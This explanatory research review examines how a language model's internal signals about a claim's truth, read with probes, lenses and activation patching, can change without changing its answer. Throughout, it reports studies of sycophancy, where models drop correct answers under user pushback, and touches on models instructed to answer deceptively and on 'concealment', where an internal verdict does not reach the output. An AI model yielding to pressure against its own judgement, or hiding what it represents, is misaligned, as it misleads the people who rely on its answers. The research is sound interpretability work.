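# Internal belief updates that never reach a language model's stated answers

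## What counts as a belief change in a language model

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given the conversation so far, it computes how likely each possible next word is, adds one of them, and repeats. Along the way it produces long lists of numbers, called activations, which users never see but researchers can record and alter. Researchers study belief change by comparing how the model's activations and its answers respond to new information or social pressure.

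Suppose a model correctly says that the capital of Australia is Canberra. A user then tells it that the capital is Sydney and asks again. The model may repeat its answer or switch to Sydney, and whichever it outputs is its stated answer. Its activations may also carry a signal that tracks whether "Canberra is the capital of Australia" is true. "Internal belief" is shorthand for such a signal, though researchers dispute whether it counts as a belief. The user's message can change the signal, the answer, both or neither.

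| | Answer stays "Canberra" | Answer becomes "Sydney" |
|---|---|---|
| **Internal signal stays with Canberra** | No update | Compliance |
| **Internal signal moves towards Sydney** | Unexpressed update | Persuasion |

Persuasion also requires the internal change to guide later answers, such as which city the Australian parliament sits in. Sycophancy means that a model agrees with a user or group instead of giving the answer it otherwise would. The term describes only the output, so a sycophantic "Sydney" could be compliance or persuasion. The grid works equally well when the user is right. A model that starts with Sydney has an unexpressed update if it registers a user's accurate correction internally but keeps answering Sydney.

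A language model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, stay the same during a conversation, while the text it processes changes. To identify a belief change, researchers therefore compare two runs, one with the user's claim and one without it (or one before the claim and one after), and look for differences at matching points.

### From text to answer

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes how a transformer works. The model cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. The vectors then pass through a long stack of layers. In each layer, attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network transforms each token's vector separately. The running vector at each position is called the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. The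 prediction of the next token depends only on the last position's vector after the last layer, so the user's "Sydney" can affect the answer only if attention carries its influence there.

A fixed matrix, the unembedding $W_U$, then turns that final vector $h_L$ into one score per vocabulary item:

$$\text{logits} = W_U \cdot \text{LayerNorm}(h_L)$$

These scores are called logits. A formula turns them into probabilities, and the program either takes the most probable token or draws one at random in proportion to its probability. The logit margin is the difference between two candidates' logits, here the logit of "Canberra" minus that of "Sydney".

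The margin can change a lot without changing the model's stated answer. In a hypothetical case, the margin falls from 6 to 2 after the user speaks. If the model had to choose between the two cities, its probability of answering "Sydney" would rise from about 0.25% to about 12%. A program that always takes the top token would still answer "Canberra" both times, because its answer flips only when the margin changes sign.

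*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) distinguishes the model's state, its scores for possible tokens, and the selection of a token. Random selection can produce a false answer even when the scores favoured the true one, so a single answer of "Sydney" may be due to chance. Shkolnikov also warns about questioning the model afterwards. If a model is told to pick a secret number and reply only "DONE", its state at that point is the same in every repetition, provided selection is deterministic. If it is then asked for the number with random selection switched on, the repetitions may give different numbers, so none of them can report a choice that already existed. The follow-up question added tokens, which created a new state. For the same reason, asking "Did you really believe me about Sydney?" is a poor test of what the activations held when the model first answered.

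### The instruments

A **probe** is a small classifier that researchers train on activations. It takes one vector, such as the residual stream in a middle layer at the end of "Canberra is the capital of Australia", and outputs a number between 0 and 1, which the researcher reads as the probability that the statement is true. The probe does not receive the text. Herrmann and Levinstein compare the task to judging from a brain scan alone whether someone believes a claim.

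Truth probes are usually trained on statements already known to be true or false, and a probe can score well by detecting a property that merely correlates with truth in that dataset. Azaria and Mitchell built truth probes that reached high accuracy on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France", but their data had no negations. Herrmann and Levinstein recount that when they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after some training on other negated sentences. The probes had therefore detected something other than truth.

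The **logit lens** needs no training. It skips the layers after a middle layer $\ell$ and applies the model's final layer norm and unembedding matrix directly to the residual stream, computing $W_U \cdot \text{LayerNorm}(h_\ell)$. This produces a ranking of the whole vocabulary, so a researcher can see how the ranks of "Canberra" and "Sydney" change from layer to layer. The method assumes that middle layers use the same coordinates as the last one. This is a fair approximation near the end of the model, but the readouts often make no sense near the start, where it is poor.

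Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, built the **Jacobian lens**, or J-lens, to correct for this. They measure how a tiny nudge to the vector at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ would shift the final-layer vectors at that position and at every later position $t'$. Then they average this effect over positions and over a thousand prompts:

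$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The J-lens multiplies a middle-layer vector by $J_\ell$ and then unembeds it, giving a list of words that the vector, on average, makes the model more likely to produce now or later. The logit lens is the special case where $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens lists *spider* in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

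The standard J-lens covers only concepts that fit into a single token, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. The component of the activations that it picks out never accounts for more than 10% of their variance. So if "Canberra" is missing from the J-lens output, the model may still carry the information in some other form.

Probes and lenses only read a model's hidden states, so researchers have to intervene to find out what a state does. One way is **activation patching**. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), a study of sycophancy, ran a model on a neutral question and stored its hidden state at one layer. It then ran the model on the same question with a user's opinion attached, swapped in the stored state at that layer, and let the remaining layers finish. It also did the reverse, moving a state from the opinion run into the neutral one. The resulting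 change in the probabilities of the answers is causal evidence that the layer's state affected them. But a patch replaces everything in that state at once, so it doesn't reveal which piece of content caused the change.

**Steering** is more selective. The researcher picks a direction $v$ in activation space, from a probe or a lens, and adds a multiple of it to the residual stream: $h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$. Gurnee and colleagues used a similar method. They replaced the *spider* component of the vector with an *ant* component, leaving the rest alone, and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, the replacement made the new answer the top-ranked one in 70% of trials with Sonnet 4.5 and in 54% with the smaller Haiku 4.5. Steering shows that a direction *can* change the answer, but not whether the model's ordinary answer depended on that direction, and a strong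 enough push can garble the output.

### Present in the activations, absent from the answer

Researchers have been training probes on neural networks for about a decade. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that probing peaked between 2016 and 2019, when researchers used it to find many kinds of information in model activations. They also urge caution about what to conclude from finding information there, and recent experiments show why.

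In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined which parts of the activation a well-regarded truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct relied on. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks an activation into many separate features, yielded 16,384 candidates. The researchers ranked these once by alignment with the probe and once by how strongly the model's True/False margin responded to them. The top 100 of each list had 12 features in common. Deleting 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the model's answers, and deleting 54 flipped 27%. Deleting an equal number that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random ones flipped 1%. The probe-only features shifted the probe's own reading more than any other group did, so someone watching only that reading would have seen a large internal change even though few answers flipped.

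The model had been instructed to answer deceptively, and deleting the features changed some of its answers without making them more honest or accurate. Out of 800 statements, 86 answers changed from True to False and 4 from False to True, regardless of the facts.

The layer at which a representation is measured also matters. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) tracked how a model represents the expertise of its conversation partner. A probe read this representation best at layer 8, but changing it there had no effect on behaviour. Changes began to have an effect only near layer 36. The result comes from one model and 28 base conversations, so the layer numbers may not apply elsewhere. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe on the last layer still recovered the right value in 73.9% of trials where the model had output the wrong one, about 37 times the chance rate.

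A model can also use the same information in one task and not in another. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced the internal *Spanish* component with *French*. The model then answered French when asked to name the language, and gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to do so, even though the word *Spanish* had been equally readable inside the model in all three cases.

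Internal states can also affect a model's output without being easy to decode. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found middle-layer states that flipped the prediction when patched, although probes could recover little about the count from them. So if a probe's reading doesn't change after the user mentions Sydney, something relevant may still have changed inside the model. If the reading changes but the answer doesn't, the model may have updated and something downstream outweighed the update, or the probe may have picked up a quantity the answer never depended on. Only an intervention on the model's internal states can distinguish these two explanations.

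### Compliance before language models

Social psychologists faced a similar problem with people, whose private opinions no instrument could measure. Herbert Kelman's classic treatment is *Compliance, identification, and internalization* (1958), which grew out of a doctoral experiment he later described in *Interests, Relationships, Identities* (2006). Seventh-graders heard a message about comic books that went against their views and then wrote essays. Instructions and an attractive reward put strong pressure on some of them to support the message, while others had much more freedom. The pressured group conformed most in their essays, but the freer group changed their attitudes most on a later questionnaire.

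Kelman calls it compliance when someone accepts influence to get a favourable reaction from another person or group, identification when they accept it to maintain a relationship, and internalization when they accept it because it fits their own values. Behaviour adopted through compliance appears only when the influencer is watching, while internalized behaviour appears whenever the topic makes it relevant.

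The 1958 experiment tested this by playing Black college freshmen one of four recorded interviews about the Supreme Court's 1954 school segregation decision. The speaker was presented as powerful, attractive, credible or none of these. The students then filled in three questionnaires: one when they had the speaker in mind and the speaker could see their answers, one when they only had the speaker in mind, and one when neither was true. The opinion change produced by the powerful speaker, unlike that produced by the credible one, depended on the speaker being able to see the answers.

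When applied to a language model, "compliance" describes only the outward pattern, not the motive, because nobody has established that a model wants approval. Kelman inferred people's private opinions from how they behaved when the influencer wasn't watching. Researchers can do something comparable with a language model by removing the user's claim from the conversation and asking again. They can also inspect the model's activations, though the two tests may disagree.

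### Two early experiments

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted a truth probe that needed no human labels. For each yes-no question they wrote two statements, one answering "Yes" and one answering "No", and recorded the activations for both. They subtracted the average "Yes" activation and the average "No" activation, so that the probe couldn't succeed by spotting the word itself. Then they trained it to give the two statements probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ that minimise

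$$\left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term pushes the two probabilities to sum to one, and the second keeps the probe from assigning 50% to everything. The resulting probe's accuracy averaged 71.2% across five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels.

Their test with misleading prompts matters more here. They put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one, and the accuracy of the model UnifiedQA fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This result belongs in the compliance cell of the grid, where the answer changes but the internal signal doesn't. The result is narrow, because the misleading prefix had little effect on most of the other models. The probe also read UnifiedQA's encoder, which processes the input before another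 part of the model writes the answer, so the error may have arisen after the point the probe read.

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) used the logit lens to find the layer where misleading examples begin to change a model's predictions. They gave eleven models text-classification tasks, preceded by worked examples whose labels were either all correct or systematically wrong. The two kinds of prompt led to similar predictions in the early layers. The predictions then diverged at a "critical layer" that was nearly the same across tasks for a given model, and accuracy on the prompts with wrong labels fell from that layer on. In GPT-J, the split came between layers 13 and 14. Switching off the layers after 16 raised GPT-J's accuracy on prompts with wrong labels from 37.4% to 47.7%, and lowered its accuracy on prompts with correct labels by only about 1.5 points.

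Most of the loss in accuracy came from attention heads (components that draw on earlier text) in the model's later layers. Some of these, called false induction heads, attend to the wrong labels in similar earlier examples and copy them. Across 14 datasets, removing five heads closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between prompts with correct labels and prompts with wrong ones.

These results don't clearly show that the model knows the truth in its middle layers and loses it in the late ones. GPT-J's 47.7% is still far below the 65.5% it reached with correct examples, and in another model, GPT-NeoX, dropping the late layers gained less than a point. Consistently mislabelled examples also differ from a user who insists on the false answer Sydney, because the examples make no claim about the world, and a reader could fairly take them to set the rule of the task.

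### When a signal deserves the word "belief"

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four tests, each of which a signal can pass to varying degrees. Accuracy requires the signal to be mostly right on matters where the model should be right. Coherence requires it to survive rewording and respect logic, so a high value for "Canberra is the capital" should come with a low value for "Canberra is not the capital". Uniformity requires the same signal, decoded the same way, to work across subjects, so one that works for capitals but not for arithmetic would fail. Use requires the signal to help determine the model's output.

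No single test is enough to identify a belief. The probe of Burns and colleagues relies mainly on coherence, but many properties other than truth are also coherent, such as whether most Westerners believe a statement. Accuracy is of little help on contested questions, because there are no agreed answers to check against.

The use test poses a problem for unexpressed updates. If the internal signal changes but the answer does not, the signal has failed to guide that output, and one could argue that it was never a belief. The natural reply is that a belief can be in use without deciding every answer. In the Spanish passage, for example, the same internal content settled the question about authors but had no effect on the continuation. A shift towards Sydney that leaves the first answer unchanged would still pass the test if it changed a later answer about the seat of parliament, but would fail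 if it never affected any output.

Some researchers define beliefs by how they guide the model, leaving truth aside. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) counts as a belief any representation of a concept that emerges in response to the input and takes part in later computation. Its example closely resembles the Sydney case. A prompt claims, citing the BBC, that the capital of France is New York. Paris and New York then count as competing beliefs, and the question is which one dominates while the model reasons. Amplifying one of them changed the final answer in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases. On this definition, a belief change is a shift in the balance between competing representations. This suits graded data but is less informative about whether the model represents either claim as *true*.

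Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, do without activations altogether. They put 16 different prompts to a model about each of 500 cases in three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting social science experiments. Some prompts asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. The hypothesis is that one hidden number $z$ between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief about that case, lies behind all 16 answers. For a yes-or-no decision $j$ they assume

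$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j \,\text{logit}(z), \qquad \beta_j > 0$$

so a higher belief always makes "yes" more likely, with each prompt having its own threshold. They infer $z$ from some of the answers and use it to predict the rest.

This works well for highly capable models. Predictions for these models ranked the held-out answers correctly in roughly 80% to 95% of comparisons, while predictions for weaker models were much less accurate. Asking one of the best models for a probability recovered over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. These results are reassuring about stated answers in ordinary conditions, but none of the prompts put the model under social pressure, and the method covers only one-off decisions about a yes-or-no unknown.

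If beliefs are inferred from answers, the grid changes meaning, because a belief can conflict with a single answer but not with the answers as a whole. Compliance would mean that a model answers "Sydney" when asked directly but still bets on Canberra. A change in activations that didn't alter any answer would not count as a belief change. Smolin and Wilder present their method as a counterpart to work on activations, since it specifies behaviour whose mechanism others might then look for.

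They also tested whether the belief belongs to the model or to the particular conversation. They had two models reason about each case several times, and asked for a probability repeatedly after each stretch of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers for a given case came from differences between the stretches of reasoning. The same weights can therefore produce noticeably different beliefs depending on the preceding text, even when the model wrote that text itself.

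## Updates that move the internal signal but not the answer

The simplest explanation for an unexpressed update, and one that involves no concealment, is that the logit margin shifts but doesn't cross zero, the threshold at which the answer flips.

Suppose a model has to choose between Canberra and Sydney, and its log-odds for Canberra (the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities) start at 3. With only two options, the log-odds equal the logit margin, and the probability of Canberra is

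$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-3}} \approx 95\%$$

The user then gives a counterargument that lowers the margin from 3 to 1. Canberra is still the top answer, with a probability of about 73%, but the odds in its favour have dropped from 20 to 1 to less than 3 to 1. A second argument of the same strength lowers the margin to −1, which reduces Canberra's probability to 27% and changes the answer to Sydney. Someone who saw only the answers would conclude that only the second argument worked, although both moved the margin equally.

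An update can also be hard to see in the probabilities. If the margin falls from 10 to 6, the shift is twice as large as the one above, but the probability only drops from 99.995% to 99.75%. Real updates may also be more complicated than subtraction. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) fit a rule in which new evidence also shrinks the model's initial margin, to between 0.20 and 0.65 of its size on arithmetic problems.

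### Whether flips cluster near the threshold

If answers work this way, pushback should mostly flip answers whose margin was already small. Huang and Zhang (2026) tested this in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* with 240 short moral scenarios. They asked each model for a verdict on each scenario 21 times to see how evenly its verdicts split. Then they replayed a conversation in which the model had given its usual verdict and a user pushed back, and compared it with the same conversation without the pushback. Across ten commercial models, a fairly confident contrary opinion raised the flip rate by about 40 percentage points more on scenarios where at least 4 of the 21 verdicts had gone against the usual one than on scenarios where all 21 had agreed.

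That fits the prediction, but contrary opinions also had an effect in the unanimous scenarios. In the three models that these opinions moved most, the unanimous scenarios contributed about half of the total effect because there were so many of them. Some may have been less settled than they looked, since 21 identical verdicts are compatible with up to a 13% chance of the opposite one, which would mean a margin as low as about 1.9.

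In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) found a sharper threshold. They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was right for a given city, and computed its confidence from the logits. They then hid its first answer and told it that another language model, which didn't exist, had picked the other option. When they described this adviser as 50% accurate, Gemma usually switched if its initial confidence was below 0.77 and usually stayed if it was above. The switching point rose to 0.92 when the adviser was described as 60% accurate, and to 0.96 at 70%.

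In log-odds, those switching points are roughly 1.2, 2.4 and 3.2. More accurate advice overcame larger margins, as we would expect if the answer is a threshold applied to a graded quantity. But the advice had far too much influence. A Bayesian reasoner would have shifted by 0, 0.4 and 0.8 in the three cases. The first shift is 0 because an adviser who is right half the time on a two-way question provides no information.

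*Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026), a study of peer pressure, fits the account less well. A model's initial confidence barely predicted which of its answers would flip, with a median AUC of 0.62. (AUC measures how well a score ranks one group above another, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) When models abandoned a correct answer, the probability of the option favoured by the pressure rose by an average of 0.79 from a starting value of 0.06, far past the threshold. If most messages have effects that large, few updates will stop short of the threshold, so we can't tell from the arithmetic alone how common unexpressed updates are.

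### A verdict behind a misplaced threshold

So far the threshold has been at even odds, where it belongs. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, studied a model for which even odds was the wrong place to draw the line. They start from a formula for a model that may output only YES or NO:

$$\text{answer} = \text{sign}(m), \qquad m = u \cdot h$$

Here $h$ is the final-layer vector at the last position, after normalisation, and $u$ is the unembedding row for YES minus the row for NO. Their dot product $m$ is the logit margin, and the model answers YES when $m$ is positive. The vector $h$ has many dimensions, but only its component along $u$ affects $m$.

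The test used 600 logic problems, made by writing each of 30 proof structures in 20 topics. Each problem appeared twice, once with its valid conclusion and once with an invalid version made by a single edit that changed its meaning. One edit swaps "application" and "module" in a sentence about which of them builds and which passes its tests, so both versions contain the same words. The model had to answer whether the conclusion followed from the premises.

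Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba, answered YES on all 1,200 trials, for an accuracy of 50%. Yet a linear probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964 on proof structures held out from the probe's training. The model's own logit margin gave an AUC of 0.887. Valid conclusions usually had a higher margin than invalid ones, but every margin was positive and so favored YES, and the average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero.

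Villuri and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by changing one number, the cutoff that the margin had to exceed for the answer to count as YES. They fitted the cutoff on 29 of the proof structures and tested it on the remaining one. Repeating this for every structure gave an accuracy of 81%. They got the same result by placing the cutoff at the median margin, which requires knowing that half the conclusions are valid but not which ones.

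Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect. The average margin fell from 4.64 to 0.01 standard deviations above zero and accuracy rose to 82%, while the ranking of the trials stayed mostly the same. The examples seem to have helped mainly by recentring the margin, and much less by improving the model's logic.

The offset also explained much of the models' sensitivity to wording. Across 90 combinations of model, phrasing, answer labels and option order, accuracy fell steadily as the offset grew (a rank correlation of −0.93). The 0.6B model had an offset of 2.6 standard deviations towards YES before any training to please people, so such training did not create it. The offset was mostly gone in the 4B version, which answered 93% of trials correctly.

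The probe's advantage over the margin also shrank with size, from 0.076 in the smallest model to 0.008 in the 8B version. So in this setting, the output scores already contained most of what a probe would reveal as hidden knowledge. The formula assumes that the model must choose one of the two words. When the 8B model could write freely, 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither YES nor NO, and its accuracy dropped to 85% even though its margins were excellent.

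The probe's high score also needs careful interpretation, because an invalid conclusion can sound implausible by itself. With the premises removed from the input, a probe still reached 0.817. But the signal did depend on whether the conclusion followed from the premises, at least when the two versions had the same words in different roles. In those cases, removing the premises cut the probe's AUC from 0.915 to 0.592.

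### Miscalibration, misalignment and absence

When a model's answers carry no information about the truth, Villuri and colleagues take two more measurements to find where the verdict was lost.

| Regime | Logit margin | Probe | What could recover the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Miscalibration** | Ranks true above false | Ranks true above false | Moving the threshold |
| **Misalignment** | Near chance | Ranks true above false | Reading the activations |
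| **Absence** | Near chance | Near chance | Nothing, because there is no verdict to find |

"Misalignment" here refers to the angle between the internal verdict and the direction $u$, not to a model's goals. Villuri and colleagues also call it concealment. The regimes can occur together. Qwen3-0.6B's failure on the logic problems was mostly miscalibration, but a little misalignment accounted for the probe's lead over the margin.

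A second task produced a case of absence. The model read a list of moves on a grid and judged whether an ant had ended up at a given position. It again answered YES every time. For paths of four to six steps, the margin's AUC was 0.54 and the probe's was 0.58, both close to chance. For paths of two or three steps, which the model could partly follow, the figures were 0.59 and 0.70. Absence means only that no linear probe found a verdict. The model may still have held one in a form such a probe can't read.

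One failure is not in the table. When the 4B model had to answer with arbitrary letters instead of YES and NO, its margin had an AUC of 0.03 under one ordering of the options. This means the margin ranked the conclusions almost perfectly in reverse, which shifting the threshold cannot fix.

All these experiments measured fixed verdicts. Villuri and colleagues didn't give a model new evidence about a question and track the change, so applying their account to updates is an inference. The algebra carries over easily, though. If a user's message changes the final vector by $\delta$, the new margin is

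$$m' = m + u \cdot \delta$$

and a positive margin turns negative only if $u \cdot \delta < -m$. An update can fail to reach the answer because it moves the margin too little, which is the counterpart of miscalibration. It can also fail because $\delta$ is nearly at right angles to $u$. In that case even a large internal change has almost no effect on the margin, as in misalignment.

A researcher could tell these two explanations apart by taking both measurements with and without the user's message. A shift in the margin would support the first explanation, and a shift in the probe alone would support the second. If neither moved, the message probably had no effect that these tools can detect. These measurements matter when a model seems stubborn. The smallest Qwen model's margins, for example, are so far above zero that a strong counterargument could affect it internally without changing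 its YES answer.

### What the answer's own text gives away

Most claims that models know more than they show come from a different design, in which the model writes an answer in its own words and a probe predicts whether the answer is correct. Villuri and colleagues also used this design, asking models to write the conclusion themselves. They compared the probes with a baseline that used ten features of the visible text, such as its length, format and completeness.

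The text features did as well as the activations or better. When a keyword match determined correctness, the text baseline reached an AUC of 0.870 on new material and the probes reached 0.856. When two stronger language models judged correctness instead, the baseline beat the probes on the 4B model by about 13 points. The text features worked because these models tended to fail by writing fragments or half-finished conclusions, which are visible in the text. A probe could therefore have scored well by detecting unfinished sentences rather than hidden knowledge.

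Reading the activations before the answer begins doesn't fully solve the problem. At that point, four measures of question difficulty, including the number of premises and prompt length, predicted correctness better than any probe did.

A model that keeps its answer after pushback may still write a longer or more hedged reply, such as "I understand the confusion, but it's Canberra". A probe that reads the activations after this reply could pick up the hedging, which is already visible in the text. To show that an update went unexpressed, an experiment needs to either limit the model to one-word answers or compare the probe with a baseline that receives the full reply. It also needs to control for the user's message, because the probe might react to the mere presence of a disagreement.

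### Conflicts between context and memory

In 2024, researchers began probing for conflicts between a model's memorised knowledge and the information in its prompt. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, gave Llama3-8B questions with a passage that either supported or contradicted its memorised answer. They trained a probe to distinguish the two cases using the activations just before the model began to answer. The probe was at chance in the early layers and peaked at about 90% accuracy around layer 14.

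A second probe predicted which source the answer would follow, and its performance peaked later, around layer 16. Zhao and colleagues concluded that the model registers a conflict before it selects a source. The gap is only about two layers, though, and the layer where a probe performs best isn't necessarily where the model uses the information.

The same group found the conflict signal in the middle layers of Llama2-7B and Gemma2-9B. In *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find features associated with following the passage or following memory, then removed some and added others in the running model. This pushed its answers towards either source more effectively than earlier steering methods had. Researchers can therefore alter which source a model follows by changing its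 internal features, and this choice is separate from detecting a conflict.

Neither result is evidence of an unexpressed update by itself. A model can register that a passage contradicts its memory without becoming any more confident in the passage's claim. The conflict probe result also pools cases where the model followed the passage with cases where it kept its memorised answer. And it compares different passages, so the probe may have picked up something odd in the edited text itself.

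In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested 31 models with prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland?" They used the logit lens to track the two candidate answers through the layers. In every model family, the candidates separated decisively only in the second half of the network. This is compatible with the 2024 results, since a conflict can be decodable before either answer is clearly ahead.

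Their behavioural results fit less well with the idea that a model has a settled way of resolving these conflicts. Changing only the wording of the question shifted the rate of memorised answers by up to 95 percentage points. Qwen3-14B, for instance, responded very differently to a plain question and to a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of". An internal shift that doesn't show in the answer under one wording might therefore show under another.

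The effect of a contradictory passage also depends on the task. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) told GPT-5.2 to ignore a passage and answer from its own knowledge. The model was right 89% of the time when the passage agreed with what it knew, 34% when the passage contradicted it plausibly, and 72% when the contradiction was absurd. Contradictions had little effect when the model only had to copy a sentence from the passage. The study measured only answers, so it can't show what happened to the internal signal when GPT-5.2 kept to its own view.

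### Confidence shifts without a flip

A direct test would select the trials in which a model kept its answer after a counterargument. It would then show that the margin or a probe's reading had moved further than it does after an irrelevant message. There is very little evidence of this kind. A handful of studies from 2025 and 2026 come close, and nearly all of them measure confidence in the output. (An exception is Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, who looked for traces of the peers' view in the activations of agents facing a unanimous majority.)

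The experiment by Kumaran and colleagues comes closest to showing an internal update that leaves the answer unchanged. When Gemma could see its first answer and received either agreeing advice or no advice, it never changed its answer, but its confidence rose. Across the whole experiment, seeing the first answer added about 0.21 to its confidence. This shows that confidence can change substantially while the answer stays the same. However, the change in these conditions was an increase, and when there was no advice, the only new information in the prompt was the model's own answer.

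When Gemma received opposing advice with its first answer on display, it switched answers in 39.2% of trials and kept its first answer in the rest. Opposing advice lowered its confidence in the first answer on average, but that average includes both groups, so the trials in which it switched could account for the entire drop.

In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas with a seven-point answer scale, and compared the probabilities of the seven points before and after an argument for another position. When that position was four or more points away, every model lost confidence in its original answer, but almost no probability moved to the position argued for. The average answer moved between 7% and 24% of the way there. The update seems to have been too weak to change the models' answers. However, Wang and Koch didn't separate the trials in which the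 most probable answer stayed the same, so some models may have moved to a neighbouring point.

The pattern also did not hold for a small set of factual questions. Three of the four models tested showed no significant effect of distance, and Qwen-3.7-Max gave no additional probability to the position argued for. A tiny probability can grow many times over and still round to zero, so the Qwen result does not rule out an update. Log-odds would have shown such a change more clearly.

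Evidence from longer conversations is more promising. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) tried to talk six models out of their answers to yes-no questions over up to four turns. After each turn, they checked the answer with a separate question that they left out of the conversation history. When an answer flipped late, the model's confidence in it had fallen gradually over the preceding turns. If output confidence counts as the internal signal, those earlier turns contain unexpressed updates, and the later flip shows that the updates accumulated until the answer changed. However, confidence was most stable for answers that never flipped, so persuasion didn't gradually weaken confidence in every answer.

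*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) recorded the probability of the chosen answer over three turns of persuasion in nine models, but averaged together the answers that flipped and those that held. Separating the two groups in those records would test the question at a larger scale with little extra work.

*CRAwDAD* (2025) offers some evidence that a model can keep its answer without any internal change. Pairs of models debated problems in causal reasoning, and models that defended their answer expressed no less confidence after being criticised. But this doesn't show that nothing changed internally, because expressed confidence can stay almost the same even when the answer changes. In *Geometric Parrots* (2026), no model's average reported confidence moved by more than 0.079 after pushback, whatever happened to its answers. GPT-5.6 Luna gave up a large share of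 its correct answers after three identical assertions, while its reported confidence rose slightly.

Different measures of confidence may not track the same thing. *Not One Belief* (2026) varied the parts of a user's reply separately. Naming an alternative moved models towards it, whether or not the user also told them they were wrong. A bare "I think that's wrong" made answers unstable without moving them towards any particular alternative. The confidence measures responded to different parts of the reply, so a fall in one of them doesn't establish that the model has moved towards the user's claim.

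The clearest record of a margin rising gradually before the answer changes comes from outside conversation. *Can an Agent Rethink What It Knows?* (2026) followed a model through a series of update steps meant to replace old facts with new ones. After eight steps, the median log-probability margin of the new answer over the old one had risen from −9.6 to −2.9, but 174 of 192 outputs still gave the old value. By step 32, none of them did. A user's statement may not change a model as gradually as these update steps did.

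Even a well-designed conversational experiment would face selection bias. A model keeps its answer only if the margin started out large or the message moved it little, so results from these held trials alone will tend to understate how far a typical counterargument moves the model. To correct for this, researchers would have to match held and flipped trials on their initial margin, or report the shift for every trial alongside whether the answer changed.

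## Models that judge a claim wrong and still adopt it

A model can also give a claim as its answer even though it judges the same claim wrong when asked about it directly. Kawada and Kellis ran a large study of this gap. In their main example, a user asks for 4 × 28 + 15 and mentions that a calculator showed 137, but the correct answer is 127.

This error is harder to spot than most. The last digit of a sum or product depends only on the last digits of the numbers in it, so the answer has to end in 7. A quick check of the last digit rules out 138, but the model has to redo the calculation to rule out 137.

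Kawada and Kellis measure three abilities. Generation is how often a model solves a problem without a suggested answer. Checking is how often it correctly judges a suggested answer when judging is its only task. Use is how often it gives the suggestion as its own answer to the original problem, counted separately for right and wrong suggestions. They test each ability with a different prompt in a separate conversation, so the model can't see its verdict from a checking trial when it gets the same suggestion in a use trial.

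Recruitment is how much a model's verdict on a suggestion affects its answer, measured by how far the answer would shift if the verdict changed and everything else stayed the same. A model can be excellent at checking suggestions and still have no recruitment, meaning that its verdicts don't affect its answers.

### How a suggestion shifts the odds

The evidence-integration law, as Kawada and Kellis call their rule, compares the suggested answer $v$ with a rival $y$. If $q$ is the model's probability for an answer before the suggestion and $p$ its probability afterwards, then

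$$\log\frac{p(v)}{p(y)} = (1+a)\,\log\frac{q(v)}{q(y)} + \phi$$

The evidence tilt $\phi$ is the shift that comes from the message. The prior weight, $1+a$, sets how much of its initial view the model keeps. Bayes' rule adds the evidence to the unchanged initial log-odds, so a Bayesian has $a = 0$ and a prior weight of 1.

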